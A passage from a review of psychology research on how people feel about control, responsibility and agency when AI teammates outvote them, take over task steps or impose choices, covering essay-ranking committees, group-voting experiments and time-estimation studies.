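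Simply believing that a partner is a machine may also matter. Rémi Sanchez and colleagues told people doing a perceptual task that their partner was either another person or a machine trained to do as well as a human. People were less confident when they thought they were working with a machine, even when they were right, according to PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence*. Nobody was outvoted in the task, but the partner's supposed ability was the same in both cases, which a fair comparison between human and AI teammates requires.

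People don't always blame themselves. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), players of a war game received suggestions from a "Defense AI" and an "Offense AI", and tended to blame bad outcomes on one of the two. This may be because people can more easily find an AI to blame when two advisers have separate jobs. With one adviser and delayed or partial feedback, a person has to choose between blaming the machine and blaming themselves. The questionnaire at the end of the study asked whether players had ever felt the need to control which targets the aircraft engaged, and whether the lack of control had affected their reliance on the AIs. Similar questions would have been very useful after the bridge votes.

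Responsibility, which is easily confused with blame, was also higher among people with AI partners than among people with human partners in the bank-lending study described earlier, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*. Both groups thought their teams had performed about equally well, and the difference in responsibility remained after controlling for perceived performance. People claiming credit for a better team or covering for a worse one therefore probably doesn't fully explain the difference. But the study used a scenario about working with a partner, and there was no vote that people could lose.

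### When one teacher sides with the machine

In the bridge experiment, one person faces two machines. In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) instead asked ten committees, each with two English teachers from China and an AI system called AESER, to rank three student essays. The AI system can overrule one teacher only if the other agrees with it, so an overruled teacher always faces a human opponent too.

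The committees met by video. Each member spent 15 minutes reading and ranking the essays alone, then presented the ranking to the others. After 15 minutes of discussion, all three voted, and the majority decided each place in the final ranking. AESER's scores came from a model trained on about a thousand essays, but a hidden researcher chose when it spoke and selected its replies from prepared templates. AESER both answered questions and asked them, typically asking when its score for an essay differed from a teacher's and nobody had spoken for five seconds.

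Eleven of the 20 teachers began with a ranking different from AESER's, and seven of those 11 later voted for AESER's. Nine of the ten committees adopted the ranking AESER had first proposed. In the tenth, the two teachers suggested that AESER change its ranking, and it did.

The teachers did not describe this as a takeover by the machine, although it looks like one. Several who had changed their minds said the other teacher had persuaded them. One said AESER had missed the decisive points. Teachers described its part in the discussion as small, and one said it had "no presence".

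Seven committees began with one teacher agreeing with AESER and the other disagreeing. Five of the seven dissenting teachers changed their judgement and adopted the majority's ranking before the final vote, so no one overruled them. The other two voted against the majority and lost. They seem to be the only people in the study who were overruled by a majority that included a machine.

Both had moved partway towards the majority before losing the vote. One, a teacher with 18 years' experience, still disagreed after her colleague spoke, but began to doubt herself when she saw that the AI's ranking was exactly the same. The other said that he judged any opinion on its merits, whether from a person or an AI, and thought that AESER's vote should count for less. Zheng and colleagues don't quote either of them as saying that they felt controlled. Two people are far too few to establish anything,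 but their responses differ enough to suggest that an average over outvoted people could hide large differences between them.

The dissenters' self-doubt resembles ordinary conformity, the tendency to go along with a majority. AESER may have added to the pressure to conform. Half of the teachers said that its training on so many essays made it more credible, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that the dissenters saw it as representing many unseen human markers. The study had no committees of three teachers, so it can't show whether a machine's agreement carries more weight than a third colleague's would. UNIST's *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (2026) reports that majorities made up entirely of AI agents can also shift opinions quickly.

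One survey question was related to submissiveness. On a seven-point scale, the seven dissenters gave the statement that AESER was powerful an average of 3.57, while their partners, who had agreed with AESER from the start, gave it 2.43. The dissenters may have rated it higher because people have more reason to notice a machine's power when it opposes them. But with only seven people in each group and widely varying answers, the difference could easily be due to chance. Even if it is real, people can consider a teammate powerful without feeling controlled by it.

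Teachers also felt less heard by AESER than by the other teacher, and the difference was statistically significant. They had some reason to feel this way, because AESER was programmed to offer a change in its ranking only if it was already unsure and the teachers disagreed with it. One teacher noticed this and said that AESER was trying to resolve its own uncertainty and had no interest in his opinion. If people value a vote as a sign of respect, voting alongside a teammate that can't take in an argument may mean rather little to them.

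When asked whether AI should have an equal vote, eight teachers were in favour and five were strongly against. Most of the others wanted conditions, such as a smaller share of the vote or a long trial period. Losing a vote doesn't explain the strong opposition, since none of those five teachers had been outvoted and three had agreed with AESER's ranking from the beginning. One of these three worried that an AI system that gave different scores from hers would weaken her control of her teaching, although AESER's ranking had fully matched her own in the meeting. People's opinions about machine authority therefore shouldn't be taken as reports of how it feels to be overruled.

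Human colleagues threatened some teachers' independence more than AESER did. One teacher said that the views of senior teachers probably accounted for more than 90% of a committee's decision. Another said that she followed senior teachers even when she disagreed. AESER had no seniority, and one teacher thought it could help with "challenging authorities". Giving a machine an equal vote could give a junior teacher more say than she would have in an all-human committee with an overbearing head of department, but Zheng and colleagues note that their committees varied too little in seniority to test this.

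An essay ranking has no correct answer, so nobody learned whether the majority had been right. The study therefore can't show whether people mind being outvoted less when the outcome is good, which is the question the bridge experiment is most informative about.

### A teammate that talks too much

An AI teammate may lower a person's standing without overruling anyone. Nia Nixon and colleagues tested this in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026). They had 33 teams of undergraduates discuss a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue in an 18-minute text chat. Sixteen teams had two students and an AI system with the persona of a fellow student, called "Clever Lamarr", and the other 17 had three students. According to Graffius's *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (2026), the researchers assigned the teams at random.

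The AI talked more than anyone else but added the least new information. Students in teams with the AI responded less to each other and reported lower status and a weaker sense of belonging than students in all-human teams. Students felt less valued the more the AI dominated the chat.

Felt status is closer to dominance-submissiveness than most things these experiments measured, but the result is hard to interpret because, as Graffius points out, the teams with an AI also had one human fewer. Each student in those teams had one person to talk to instead of two, which could make anyone feel less valued even if the AI had said nothing. A better comparison would replace the AI with a talkative human, or remove it and leave the two students on their own.

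The link between the AI's dominance and feeling undervalued is also only a correlation, because the researchers didn't vary how much the AI talked. An AI that posts constantly might make students feel unimportant, or students who already feel unimportant might go quiet and leave the AI to do most of the talking. The researchers also used a single persona on a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and only three men took part in the teams with the AI. Still, Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025), from the same group, found that GPT-4 teammates also often took a dominant role in solving problems with students.

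Influence over shared resources is closer to authority than talk is. *Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence* compared AI teammates whose influence over a team's resources grew or shrank over time. People found the work more mentally demanding beside a highly influential AI. Their own performance could improve when the AI's influence shrank, but could stop improving when it grew. This suggests that people who learn that the machine will handle things may gradually stop getting better at the task, an effect that a study of a few votes would miss.

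Some people respond by trying to do more themselves. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams used remote controllers to pass through a series of rings. Participants made significantly more control movements with an AI teammate than in all-human teams, at every level of difficulty, and the extra movements were associated with worse performance. The paper interprets them as a heightened need to assert control or to make up for the AI's perceived shortcomings. Those two motives are hard to separate when a person can grab the controls. They would be easier to separate in a vote, because once the agent proves competent, only someone asserting control should keep proposing the thicker beam.

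## Experiments on votes, outcomes and felt responsibility

A person who loses a vote usually learns the outcome of the decision soon afterwards, so it is hard to tell whether the loss or the outcome changed their feelings. Two experiments published in 2022 separate the two effects by setting the votes and outcomes in advance. Participants lose half the votes, and good and bad outcomes are equally common whether they win or lose. Both experiments use human groups and ask people how responsible they feel, not how much control they have.

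### What carries over from human groups

The effects of how often a vote is pivotal, of being on the losing side and of the outcome itself should persist when people's teammates are replaced by AIs that vote the same way. The effect of having teammates present may persist too, since Pagliari and colleagues cite experiments in which the presence of either another person or a robot lowered people's sense of agency.

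In the human groups, participants never spoke to the other players and learned only how those players had voted, so an AI agent that only votes would look much the same on the screen.

Effects that depend on who the other voters are may not carry over to votes with AI agents. People can share blame with colleagues because colleagues can feel guilty or lose their jobs, and they can take a colleague's agreement as approval. An AI agent has no job to lose, and its agreement may please people less. It also can't receive a prize or suffer a loss, and this matters a good deal for how responsible people feel.

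### Losing the vote and losing the gamble

El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami (2022), in *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*, analysed data from 40 people who each played 384 rounds of a gambling game. In each round, participants saw pictures of two gambling devices and tried to pick the one more likely to pay out. They believed that some devices had better odds, but every device paid out half the time.

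Before each round, participants learned from a cue who would decide. In some rounds they chose alone. In others they chose with one other player, and only one of the two choices took effect, or they voted in a group of five, and the majority decided. In the remaining rounds another player chose for them, and they pressed a button that had no effect. Only the participant could win money, no matter who chose.

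Participants rated how responsible they felt for the outcome, in some rounds just before seeing it and in others just after. The table shows the average fall in these ratings alongside the chance, under the rules, that a participant's choice decided the round. For the group of five, this chance is based on the other four players voting at random, in which case they split two against two in 6 of 16 equally likely cases.

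| Who decides | Chance that the participant's choice decides | Fall in felt responsibility from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The participant alone | 1 | – |
| One of two players | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| A majority of five | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Another player | 0 | 0.96 |

The falls are in standard deviations of each participant's own ratings. They roughly match how much control participants lost under the rules of the game. Adding a second player lowered ratings a lot, and adding three more lowered them only slightly further. The largest fall came when participants lost their vote, even though they had less control left to lose by then. Perhaps having a say makes people feel responsible beyond the weight of their vote, much as it makes a procedure seem fairer. But participants also had nothing to think about in rounds without a vote, which could have caused the same fall.

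El Zein and colleagues then compared the ratings before and after the outcome. Felt responsibility rose after the outcome when the pair or group had made the same choice as the participant, and generally fell when it had made the other choice. Good outcomes were equally common in both cases, so the outcome can't explain the difference. Losing the vote itself affected how responsible participants felt, which means they didn't judge their part in the decision only by how it turned out.

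Participants felt more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones. This self-serving bias was about the same size whether they chose alone (0.28 standard deviations), in a pair (0.25) or in a group of five (0.29). When another player chose for them, the difference was only 0.09 and not statistically significant, though a small bias may have remained. A person outvoted by AI teammates is more like the group members, since both have at least taken part in the decision. Someone whose car brakes before they have noticed any danger is more like the participant whose button press had no effect.

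El Zein and colleagues found that participants claimed more credit for a good outcome when others had agreed with them than when they had chosen alone. Participants did not disown the bad outcomes of group choices they had voted for, although they disowned some of the bad outcomes of choices they had made alone. The researchers had expected people to claim a group's successes and blame the other members for its failures.

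These two results may have a common cause. Participants gave the earlier rating immediately after choosing, when they may not yet have known how the others had voted. Learning that the group had agreed with them would then have raised their sense of responsibility. This would add to the credit they claimed after a good outcome and cancel out the urge to disown a bad one. The same timing could also explain much of the fall in felt responsibility after a lost vote.

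The experiment comes close to testing the theories of agency against each other, but it doesn't settle whether a good outcome makes up for losing a vote. El Zein and colleagues report an overall fall after lost votes but don't compare good outcomes with bad ones. In the group of five, each participant also gave only eight ratings after losing a vote and seeing a good outcome.

Participants did all this in a scanner that used magnetoencephalography, which tracks the weak magnetic fields of active brain cells millisecond by millisecond. Between 200 and 300 milliseconds after an outcome appeared, the brain's response was strongest when participants had chosen alone. It was weaker when they had chosen in a pair, weaker still in a group, and weakest when another player had chosen. The pattern did not depend on whether the outcome was good or bad.

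El Zein and colleagues interpret the weaker response as a reduced sense of agency, partly because it came from regions that earlier studies had linked to agency. But those regions have other functions too, and nobody asked participants how much control they felt. Participants also thought they were learning which devices paid best. They may have attended less to an outcome when somebody else had picked, because they could learn less from it about their own skill at picking. El Zein and colleagues accept that changes in learning may have contributed, but expect that a change in responsibility would cause the change in learning rather than the reverse.

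### Who receives the outcome

*How responsibility attributions to self and others relate to outcome ownership* (Jaquiery, El Zein and colleagues, 2022) considered who gets the result of a group decision, which most studies of group decisions leave out. Its 500 participants played 72 rounds online in groups of three. Each player voted for one of two gambles, and the majority decided. One player then received the outcome, either a reward or nothing, and the participant rated all three players' responsibility from 0 to 100.

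The researchers had fixed the outcomes beforehand, and players learned who would receive the outcome only after the vote, so receiving it couldn't have given anyone more control. Participants still rated their own responsibility higher on average when they received the outcome (60.2) than when another player did (55.3). They also rated it higher after a reward (58.6) than after no reward (55.3).

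A reward raised participants' ratings of their own responsibility by 9 points when they received the outcome themselves, but by only 0.3 points when another player did. The pattern was similar but weaker when they rated other players, whom they credited with about 5 points more responsibility for a reward those players had received themselves.

This result matters for human-AI teams because the human is the only member who can receive anything. If the bridge designer earns a bonus for a strong bridge, the designer always has a personal stake in the outcome, which should have a large effect on felt responsibility. If the designer gets the same pay either way, the effect may be slight. So two experiments on AI teammates could disagree about whether outcomes matter simply because only one paid people for good results.

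The effect of losing the vote is harder to isolate in this experiment because the published averages for majority and minority rounds combine participants' ratings of themselves with their ratings of the other two players. The combined average was about 64.7 when the participant was in the majority and 58.5 when in the minority.

The fall in self-ratings may have been much larger. Each round contributes one rating of the self and two of others, so if *S* is the change in self-ratings and *O* the change in ratings of others,

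(*S* + 2*O*)/3 ≈ −6.1.

If participants rated the others at least as highly after losing as after winning, *O* is zero or more, and self-ratings must have fallen by at least 18 points. This assumption is plausible because both other players are on the winning side when a participant loses by two votes to one, and Jaquiery and colleagues mention increased ratings of others in minority rounds. However, the 18-point minimum is still an inference from combined averages.

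One published comparison reports self-ratings separately. Receiving the outcome made self-ratings more sensitive to reward, by 5.7 points for participants in the majority and 11.8 points for those in the minority. Participants who had voted against the winning gamble may have felt more responsible when it paid them, or less responsible when it paid somebody else. Either way, the outcome influenced their sense of responsibility for a decision they had opposed. This would be expected if people infer their responsibility from the outcome, but the comparator model doesn't predict it.

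Participants lost half of the votes, twice as often as they would have with two players who chose at random. This is more like a designer working with two AI teammates that tend to favor the same options as each other but not the ones the designer prefers. Another limitation, which Jaquiery and colleagues point out, is that participants gave no ratings before the outcome, so the results can't show whether a reward raises felt responsibility, the lack of one lowers it, or both.

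Participants' ratings for the three players added up to about 185 out of 100. Jaquiery and colleagues found this surprising, since three equally responsible players might be expected to get 33 each. But responsibility doesn't have to be a fixed amount that people divide up. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes a formal measure based on how many other votes would have to change before a given vote became pivotal. If that number is *k*, a winning voter's degree of responsibility is

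1/(*k* + 1).

In an 11–0 vote, five other votes must change before any one vote is pivotal, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, every winning vote is already pivotal, so each voter on the winning side has a responsibility of 1. *Responsibility and blame*, which sets out the same measure, gives a degree of 0 to anything that did not cause the result, such as a vote for the losing side.

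In a team of three, the measure gives each voter a responsibility of 1/2 after a unanimous decision. After a 2–1 decision, it gives each voter in the majority 1 and the dissenter 0. The totals, 1.5 and 2, both exceed 1, so participants' total of 185 out of 100 is not obviously a mistake. Because the shares need not add up to 1, a person can also hold an AI teammate fully responsible for a decision without feeling any less responsible themselves.

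### Joining a group and leaving it

If sharing a decision makes people feel less responsible, they may prefer to decide in a group when things go wrong. *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual* (El Zein and Bahrami, 2020) tested this in two online experiments with 125 and 496 participants. In each of 48 rounds, participants first chose whether to play alone or in a group of five, where the majority would decide. They then picked one of two lotteries and saw what both had paid.

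The other players' votes came from people who had played earlier. In the first experiment, those players had already decided the group's choice, so the participant's vote changed nothing. In the second, the participant's vote counted. Many results were similar in both experiments, which suggests that people were responding to the control they believed they had.

About half of the participants nearly always played alone or nearly always played in a group, whatever the outcome. The rest were more likely to switch after a bad outcome than after a good one, whether they were joining a group or leaving one. They may therefore have been trying something else after a loss, rather than seeking to share responsibility.

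A more detailed result favours El Zein and Bahrami's explanation. The worse the outcome, the more likely people playing alone were to join a group next time, but the size of the outcome made no difference for people already in a group. The effect was significant in the second experiment and in both experiments combined, but not in the first.

In both experiments, participants who had been in the minority on a vote were also less likely to play in a group in the next round than those who had been in the majority. This may be the closest these studies come to behavioural evidence that people dislike losing votes. Participants could leave their group freely, which few employees can do when their employer assigns them an AI teammate.

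El Zein and Bahrami also tested how well people chose in the round after a bad outcome by measuring how closely their choices followed expected value, the average payoff weighted by probability. For example, a lottery with an 80% chance of winning 50 and a 20% chance of losing 50 has an expected value of 30. When people had chosen alone, they followed expected value less closely after a bad outcome than after a good one. When they had been in a majority, their choices were no worse after a bad outcome, and when they had been in a minority, they followed expected value more closely.

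El Zein and Bahrami suggest that members of a majority think in "we-mode", so a shared failure unsettles them less, while members of a minority see the group as separate individuals. A simpler account of the minority may be that people rely more on their own way of choosing after it succeeds and less after it fails. El Zein and Bahrami counted an outcome as bad if the other lottery would have paid more. Someone in the minority had voted for that other lottery, so a bad outcome for the group meant their own choice had been the better one.

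That account explains the results for people who played alone and people in the minority, but not why a failure left members of the majority unaffected. The minority result is also fairly weak, since it was significant in the first experiment but not the second. If it holds, an outvoted bridge designer should become surer of their own method when the agents' choice turns out worse. The bridge experiment found no consistent link between outcomes and self-confidence, although confidence is not the same as the quality of the next choice.

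Participants in these two experiments never rated how responsible they felt. People in groups gave less weight to expected value and to possible regret, and El Zein and Bahrami infer from this that they felt less responsible. The researchers acknowledge that people may also have joined groups to save effort.

### Whether voters behave as if they were less responsible

People who really feel less responsible when they vote should be more willing to vote selfishly. In *Voting and (im)moral behavior*, Hansson, Persson and Tinghög (2022) found no sign of this in three experiments with 1,983 people. In the first, participants could take some money or donate it for measles vaccines. Of those who decided alone, 21.1% took the money, compared with 21.4% of those who voted in groups of 49.

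In the second experiment, groups of five could take money from a charitable donation. Participants chose to take it in 51% of decisions when each acted alone and in 44% when the majority decided, so voting made people slightly less selfish. A third experiment, which used the middle proposal in each group instead of a majority vote, found no significant difference. People who thought their vote was likely to decide the outcome were no less selfish than people who thought it wasn't.

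The second experiment may not be a pure test of shared responsibility, because the vote also raised the stakes. Someone acting alone could take 30 tokens from the charity. Someone casting the pivotal vote took 150 tokens, 30 for each of the five members, but still received only 30. A voter who cared about the charity had less chance of affecting the result but more reason to vote generously. This problem doesn't affect the first experiment's comparison in the same way if voters thought they had only a tiny chance of being pivotal among 49 people.

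Hansson and colleagues studied what people do before they know the result, whereas El Zein and colleagues and Jaquiery and colleagues asked people how they felt about particular outcomes. Both sets of findings can be true, because a person may report feeling less responsible as one of five voters and still vote as conscientiously as they would choose alone. If outvoted people report feeling less responsible, that is therefore only weak evidence that they have stopped caring how the team decides.

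### Responsibility beside an AI partner

The evidence on AI partners comes from situations in which nobody loses a vote. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* reports four studies with 1,801 participants in total. The first used the bank-lending scenario described earlier. Participants imagined being the bank employee in some studies and judged an employee from outside in others. The employee worked with either an AI system or a human colleague, and the team made a mistake that was not attributed to either member.

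Outside observers assigned the employee more of the responsibility when their partner was an AI system, by 11 to 14 points out of 100 in one study and 9 points in another. People who imagined themselves in the job also assigned themselves more responsibility, by 7 to 10 points. It made no significant difference whether the team had falsified customers' finances or misnumbered their files.

In the later studies, the slider had the human at one end and the partner at the other, so assigning more responsibility to one meant assigning less to the other. The results therefore don't establish that working with AI makes people feel more responsible. Participants may have felt exactly as responsible as they would have beside a human colleague, but moved the slider towards themselves because they thought it odd to blame a machine. Separate ratings for each member, like those in the experiment with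 three voters, would show which happened.

The paper's explanation is that people see an AI system as less autonomous than a colleague. In the study that tested this, perceived autonomy accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point difference in responsibility ratings. However, participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, and the researchers did not vary how much freedom the AI had. Some participants may have blamed the human and then rated the human as more autonomous to match.

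If the explanation is right, the effect should weaken when a machine has the authority to overrule people, because the AI would seem more autonomous and the human less so. The paper suggests testing whether the effect reverses when the AI has broad authority or when procedures constrain the human. Until someone does, these results don't show that people outvoted by AI agents feel more responsible than people outvoted by colleagues. All the scenarios also ended badly, so the results don't cover credit for success.

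People do sometimes hand responsibility to a machine. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people dividing money with a recipient could involve an AI system in the decision. Those who did gave the recipient significantly less, and those who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. Perhaps because it gave them an excuse, these people had chosen to involve the AI, whereas the bank employee had been paired with one. A person overruled by a machine has not chosen to involve it, but may still find it a convenient excuse.

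Assigning blame gets harder when there are several AI systems and the result comes late. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* describes a war game in which 26 players each had seven minutes to divide five aircraft between defence and attack, with an AI adviser for each. Players made a decision every minute but saw the final score only at the end.

Scores depended mostly on when players sent out their defending aircraft, but after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late and left their defence unchanged. The paper concludes that they had blamed the wrong decision, and therefore the wrong adviser.

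That conclusion is inferred from what players changed. A player might hold back attacking aircraft after a defeat out of caution, without blaming the attack adviser. The researchers asked players about each adviser's mistakes but did not analyse the answers for the paper. They also judged players against the strategy that had scored best in their own games and against a sequence of AI suggestions that some players never saw.

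The players always had the final say, so the game tested blame rather than the effects of being overruled. Still, a similar problem could arise in a voting team that saw its bridge tested only after twenty votes. A designer who had won some votes and lost others couldn't tell whether their own changes or the agents' had weakened the bridge. The designer then couldn't use the outcome to feel better about a particular lost vote or to show they had been right about it.

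The same paper cites a 2025 study by Joe Brailsford and colleagues in which people tended to share responsibility with everyday AI systems for good outcomes, but to assign bad ones to a single party, sometimes the human and sometimes the AI. This is some evidence that whether an outcome is good or bad matters with machines as it does in human groups. It also suggests that an average rating after failures could be misleading, since it may combine people who blame themselves entirely with people who blame the machine entirely.

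### Whether responsibility can stand in for control

El Zein and colleagues treat responsibility as closely tied to control. They define it as a person's judgement of the causal link between a decision and its outcome, and in their experiment, participants' ratings of responsibility fell as their share in the decision shrank. If responsibility and control always moved together, researchers could use the many studies of responsibility to predict how people feel when a machine overrules them.

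The two do have a common root. *The psychology of volition* adopts Epicurus's idea that people feel responsible when they believe they caused an action and could have chosen another. Losing a vote affects these beliefs differently. Outvoted designers know they did not cause the joint to move, but they may still wonder whether they could have argued better or warned the team sooner, and so feel responsible.

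The experiment on who receives the outcome is the clearest evidence that felt responsibility can change while control stays the same. Participants who happened to receive the reward felt more responsible for it, although the vote was already over. Nobody asked participants whether they also felt more in control. They might well have, because ratings of control and agency also depend on more than actual control.

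In *Beyond self-serving bias*, Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2017) found that people reported less agency over the outcomes of their own actions when another person could have acted, even though it was always obvious who had caused each outcome. In *Losing Control in Social Situations*, participants reported less agency when they lost more points and when another player was present. The two effects were independent, so participants weren't simply using the other player as an excuse for their worst losses.

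Acting with others and getting bad outcomes thus both lower ratings of agency as well as ratings of responsibility. For these two influences, a study of responsibility is a reasonable guide to whether felt control will rise or fall, but not by how much. It is a poorer guide where people have duties, since an employee may accept responsibility for an AI system's decision without feeling in control of it, as a supervisor does for a junior colleague's mistake.

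Machines with authority are likely to widen this gap. *Who is controlling whom?*, which discusses AI in security decisions, warns that people who formally keep the power to decide could become "moral scapegoats" for an AI system's mistakes. If a machine reverses a doctor's diagnosis and the patient is harmed, the doctor may report that they had no control and still feel responsible for the patient.

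## Laboratory measures of agency when a machine can act

Laboratory studies of agency come closer to measuring felt control than studies of responsibility do. In these studies, a machine takes over part of a task or stands ready to, and researchers ask people how much control they had, measure temporal binding, or both. The machines rarely overrule anyone, because participants usually haven't made a judgement that the machine could replace. The results are more relevant to machines that act first, such as an emergency brake, than to votes.

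*Sense of Agency*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, points out that asking people "Did you do that?" may seem bizarre when nobody else could have done it. The question makes more sense when a machine could also have acted. But Wen and colleagues warn that people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if they feel equally in control in all of them. This is one reason researchers also measure binding.

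### How an interval-estimation trial works

In an interval-estimation trial, a person presses a key, hears a tone after a delay, and estimates how long the delay was. The researcher varies the delay so that people can't settle on a standard answer. In this hypothetical example, the real delay is 600 milliseconds and one participant gives the average estimates below.

| What the participant does | Average estimate | Estimate minus delay | Estimate divided by delay |
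|---|---|---|---|
| Watches a light come on, then hears the tone | 630 ms | +30 ms | 1.05 |
| Presses a key of their own choice | 510 ms | −90 ms | 0.85 |
| Presses the key a machine has picked | 570 ms | −30 ms | 0.95 |

The watching condition shows how this participant judges time when they do nothing. A free choice shortens the estimate by 120 milliseconds relative to watching, and a machine's choice shortens it by only 60. A researcher who treats binding as a measure of agency would conclude that the machine had halved the participant's sense of agency. Without the watching condition, the researcher could say only that the estimate was 60 milliseconds shorter after a free choice than after a machine's choice.

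Individual estimates vary so much that researchers have to average many of them. Wen and colleagues consider binding too noisy to use on a single trial, so it can't show how someone felt about one decision.

### An autopilot that takes over step by step

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012), 13 people supervised a simulated aircraft. They came from the French aerospace lab but had no particular expertise in flying. On each trial, another aircraft appeared on the flight path, and the participant or the autopilot chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. A message then reported whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict.

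At the lowest level of automation, the participant chose the heading, set it and pressed the button. At the second level, the autopilot chose the heading. At the third, it also set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button. At the highest level, the autopilot did all three steps and the participant watched. Participants estimated the time between the button press and the message, which was 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds. After nine trials at each level, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

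The estimates grew longer and the ratings fell with each step the autopilot took over. At full automation, participants made no button press and timed the interval from a light instead, so that level is hard to compare with the others. At the other three levels, they pressed the same button and waited for the same message, so binding must have weakened across those levels because of what happened before the press. Berberian and colleagues conclude that choosing and planning an action contribute to the sense of agency, as does carrying it out.

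Participants tended to give higher ratings at the levels where they estimated shorter intervals, which indicate stronger binding (average within-participant correlation of −0.84 across the four levels). This is weaker evidence of a link than it appears, because any two measures that change steadily over four levels will correlate strongly. It is also compatible with Dewey and Knoblich's finding that people with stronger binding did not report more agency, since both measures can respond to a large change in control without showing which people feel most in control.

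Participants may also have judged time differently because automation left them less busy. People tend to underestimate an interval when something else occupies their attention, and working out a heading and turning a wheel takes more thought than pressing a button. If being busy shortened every estimate by 10%, the difference would be 75 milliseconds at the shortest delay and 225 at the longest. The results roughly fit this pattern, since automation made no significant difference at 750 milliseconds but a large one at the longer delays. Berberian and colleagues instead suggest that binding depends on how quickly people expect a particular system to respond.

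Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment in which a computer helped people move a mouse pointer onto a target. Binding persisted with a little assistance but weakened significantly with more, even though the computer was doing what people wanted. In a similar joystick task, binding weakened with automation when people missed the target, but not when they hit it. Reaching a goal may therefore partly offset the effect of lost control on binding as well as on ratings.

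### An assistant that makes the choice

The autopilot took over whole steps of a task, whereas the machine in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) only chose which key a person would press. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots, worked out whether it was heading left or right, and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. They chose the arrow themselves on half of the 432 trials and had to press the one the system marked on the other half. A message at the start of each trial showed who would choose.

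A sound followed each press. Participants estimated the delay between the press and the sound, then learned whether the choice had been right. The researchers used three versions of the system, one less accurate than the participants on average, one about as accurate and one more accurate. On half the trials, the system also displayed its confidence in each direction. After excluding six people whose estimates bore little relation to the real delays, the researchers analysed data from 34.

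| System's reliability | Estimated minus actual delay | Agreement with imposed choices (1 to 8) | Rated usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −159 ms | 4.9 | 45 |
| Medium | −146 ms | 5.7 | 55 |
| High | −127 ms | 6.3 | 67 |

A more negative figure in the second column means stronger binding, so binding was strongest with the system people found least useful. They were also much less satisfied with it than with the most reliable one. Reliability affected binding only when the system displayed its confidence. The figures were then −184 milliseconds for the least reliable system and −121 milliseconds for the most reliable.

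Overall, binding was slightly stronger when the system imposed a choice than when participants chose freely, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. On trials without the confidence display, binding was clearly stronger for imposed choices (−156 milliseconds) than for free ones (−121 milliseconds). If binding measures the sense of agency, participants felt more agency when the system told them what to press.

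Vantrepotte and colleagues instead think that an unreliable system makes people put more mental effort into the task, and that binding reflects this effort. They suggest that ratings of acceptability are closer to the operator's experience of control. If they are right, the binding results are weak evidence of whether people felt in control. The researchers did not collect ratings of control, because people who had just reported feeling in control might then have rated the system as more acceptable.

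Some imposed choices came close to overruling the participant. Participants who chose for themselves were right on 94% of easy trials, so when the unreliable system marked the wrong arrow on one of these trials, participants usually had to press a key they believed was wrong. Participants rated their agreement with every imposed choice, but the researchers compared binding by the system's overall reliability, not by agreement. Sorting the same trials by agreement could show whether acting against one's own judgement changes binding.

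Very high levels of help may reduce people's sense of control even when they perform better. Vantrepotte and colleagues cite work by Ueda and colleagues in which low to medium levels of assistance increased people's sense of agency, but automation above 90% reduced it. Performance kept improving above that level, but people could no longer credit themselves with it. In a voting team, a person whose agents nearly always agree may also struggle to see a strong bridge as their own work.

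### Acting under orders

People who obey orders also act on choices imposed by someone else. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016), pairs of participants took turns as "agent" and "victim". The agent pressed one key to harm the victim and another to do no harm. The harm was a loss of money for some pairs and a painful electric shock for others, and in both cases the agent earned money by inflicting it. In one condition the agent chose freely, and in another the experimenter stood beside the agent and ordered them to press a particular key.

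A tone followed each press. Agents estimated the delay at 437 milliseconds on average under orders and 370 when they chose freely. A second experiment, which used only shocks, produced a similar difference (425 against 366 milliseconds). Estimates under orders were about as long as those after passive movements. Participants in the second experiment said they felt less responsible under orders.

An order adds an event before the key press, which might itself have affected how people judged time. *Only giving orders?*, a follow-up, concludes that this can't explain the result, because binding was again weaker under orders in a version designed to rule out that explanation. However, *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing* found that orders affected the interval estimates of junior cadets and civilian students differently.

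Orders from a machine may have a similar effect. *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency over humanoid robot actions* describes an experiment in which people either chose one of four keys or followed instructions from a person or a humanoid robot. Binding was strongest when they chose freely. When the robot gave the instructions, binding was stronger among people who saw it as more human-like.

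It is therefore puzzling that the dot-cloud system's choices did not weaken binding. Participants in the dot task could try to work out the right answer even when the system chose, whereas someone ordered by an experimenter to press a key has nothing left to work out. This difference could explain both results if binding reflects mental effort. The experimenter's physical presence and the harm to another person could also have mattered.

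None of these people was strictly overruled, because they received the instruction before acting and then carried it out themselves. An outvoted designer doesn't have to move the joint personally, whereas a doctor who has to sign off a machine's diagnosis is closer to the participants who followed orders.

### A partner that might step in

A machine can also affect how people feel about their own actions when it does not intervene. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) had people watch a circle grow on a screen and press a key to stop it before it turned red. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if it turned red. They played either alone or with "Bobby", a smiling virtual partner that could also stop the circle.

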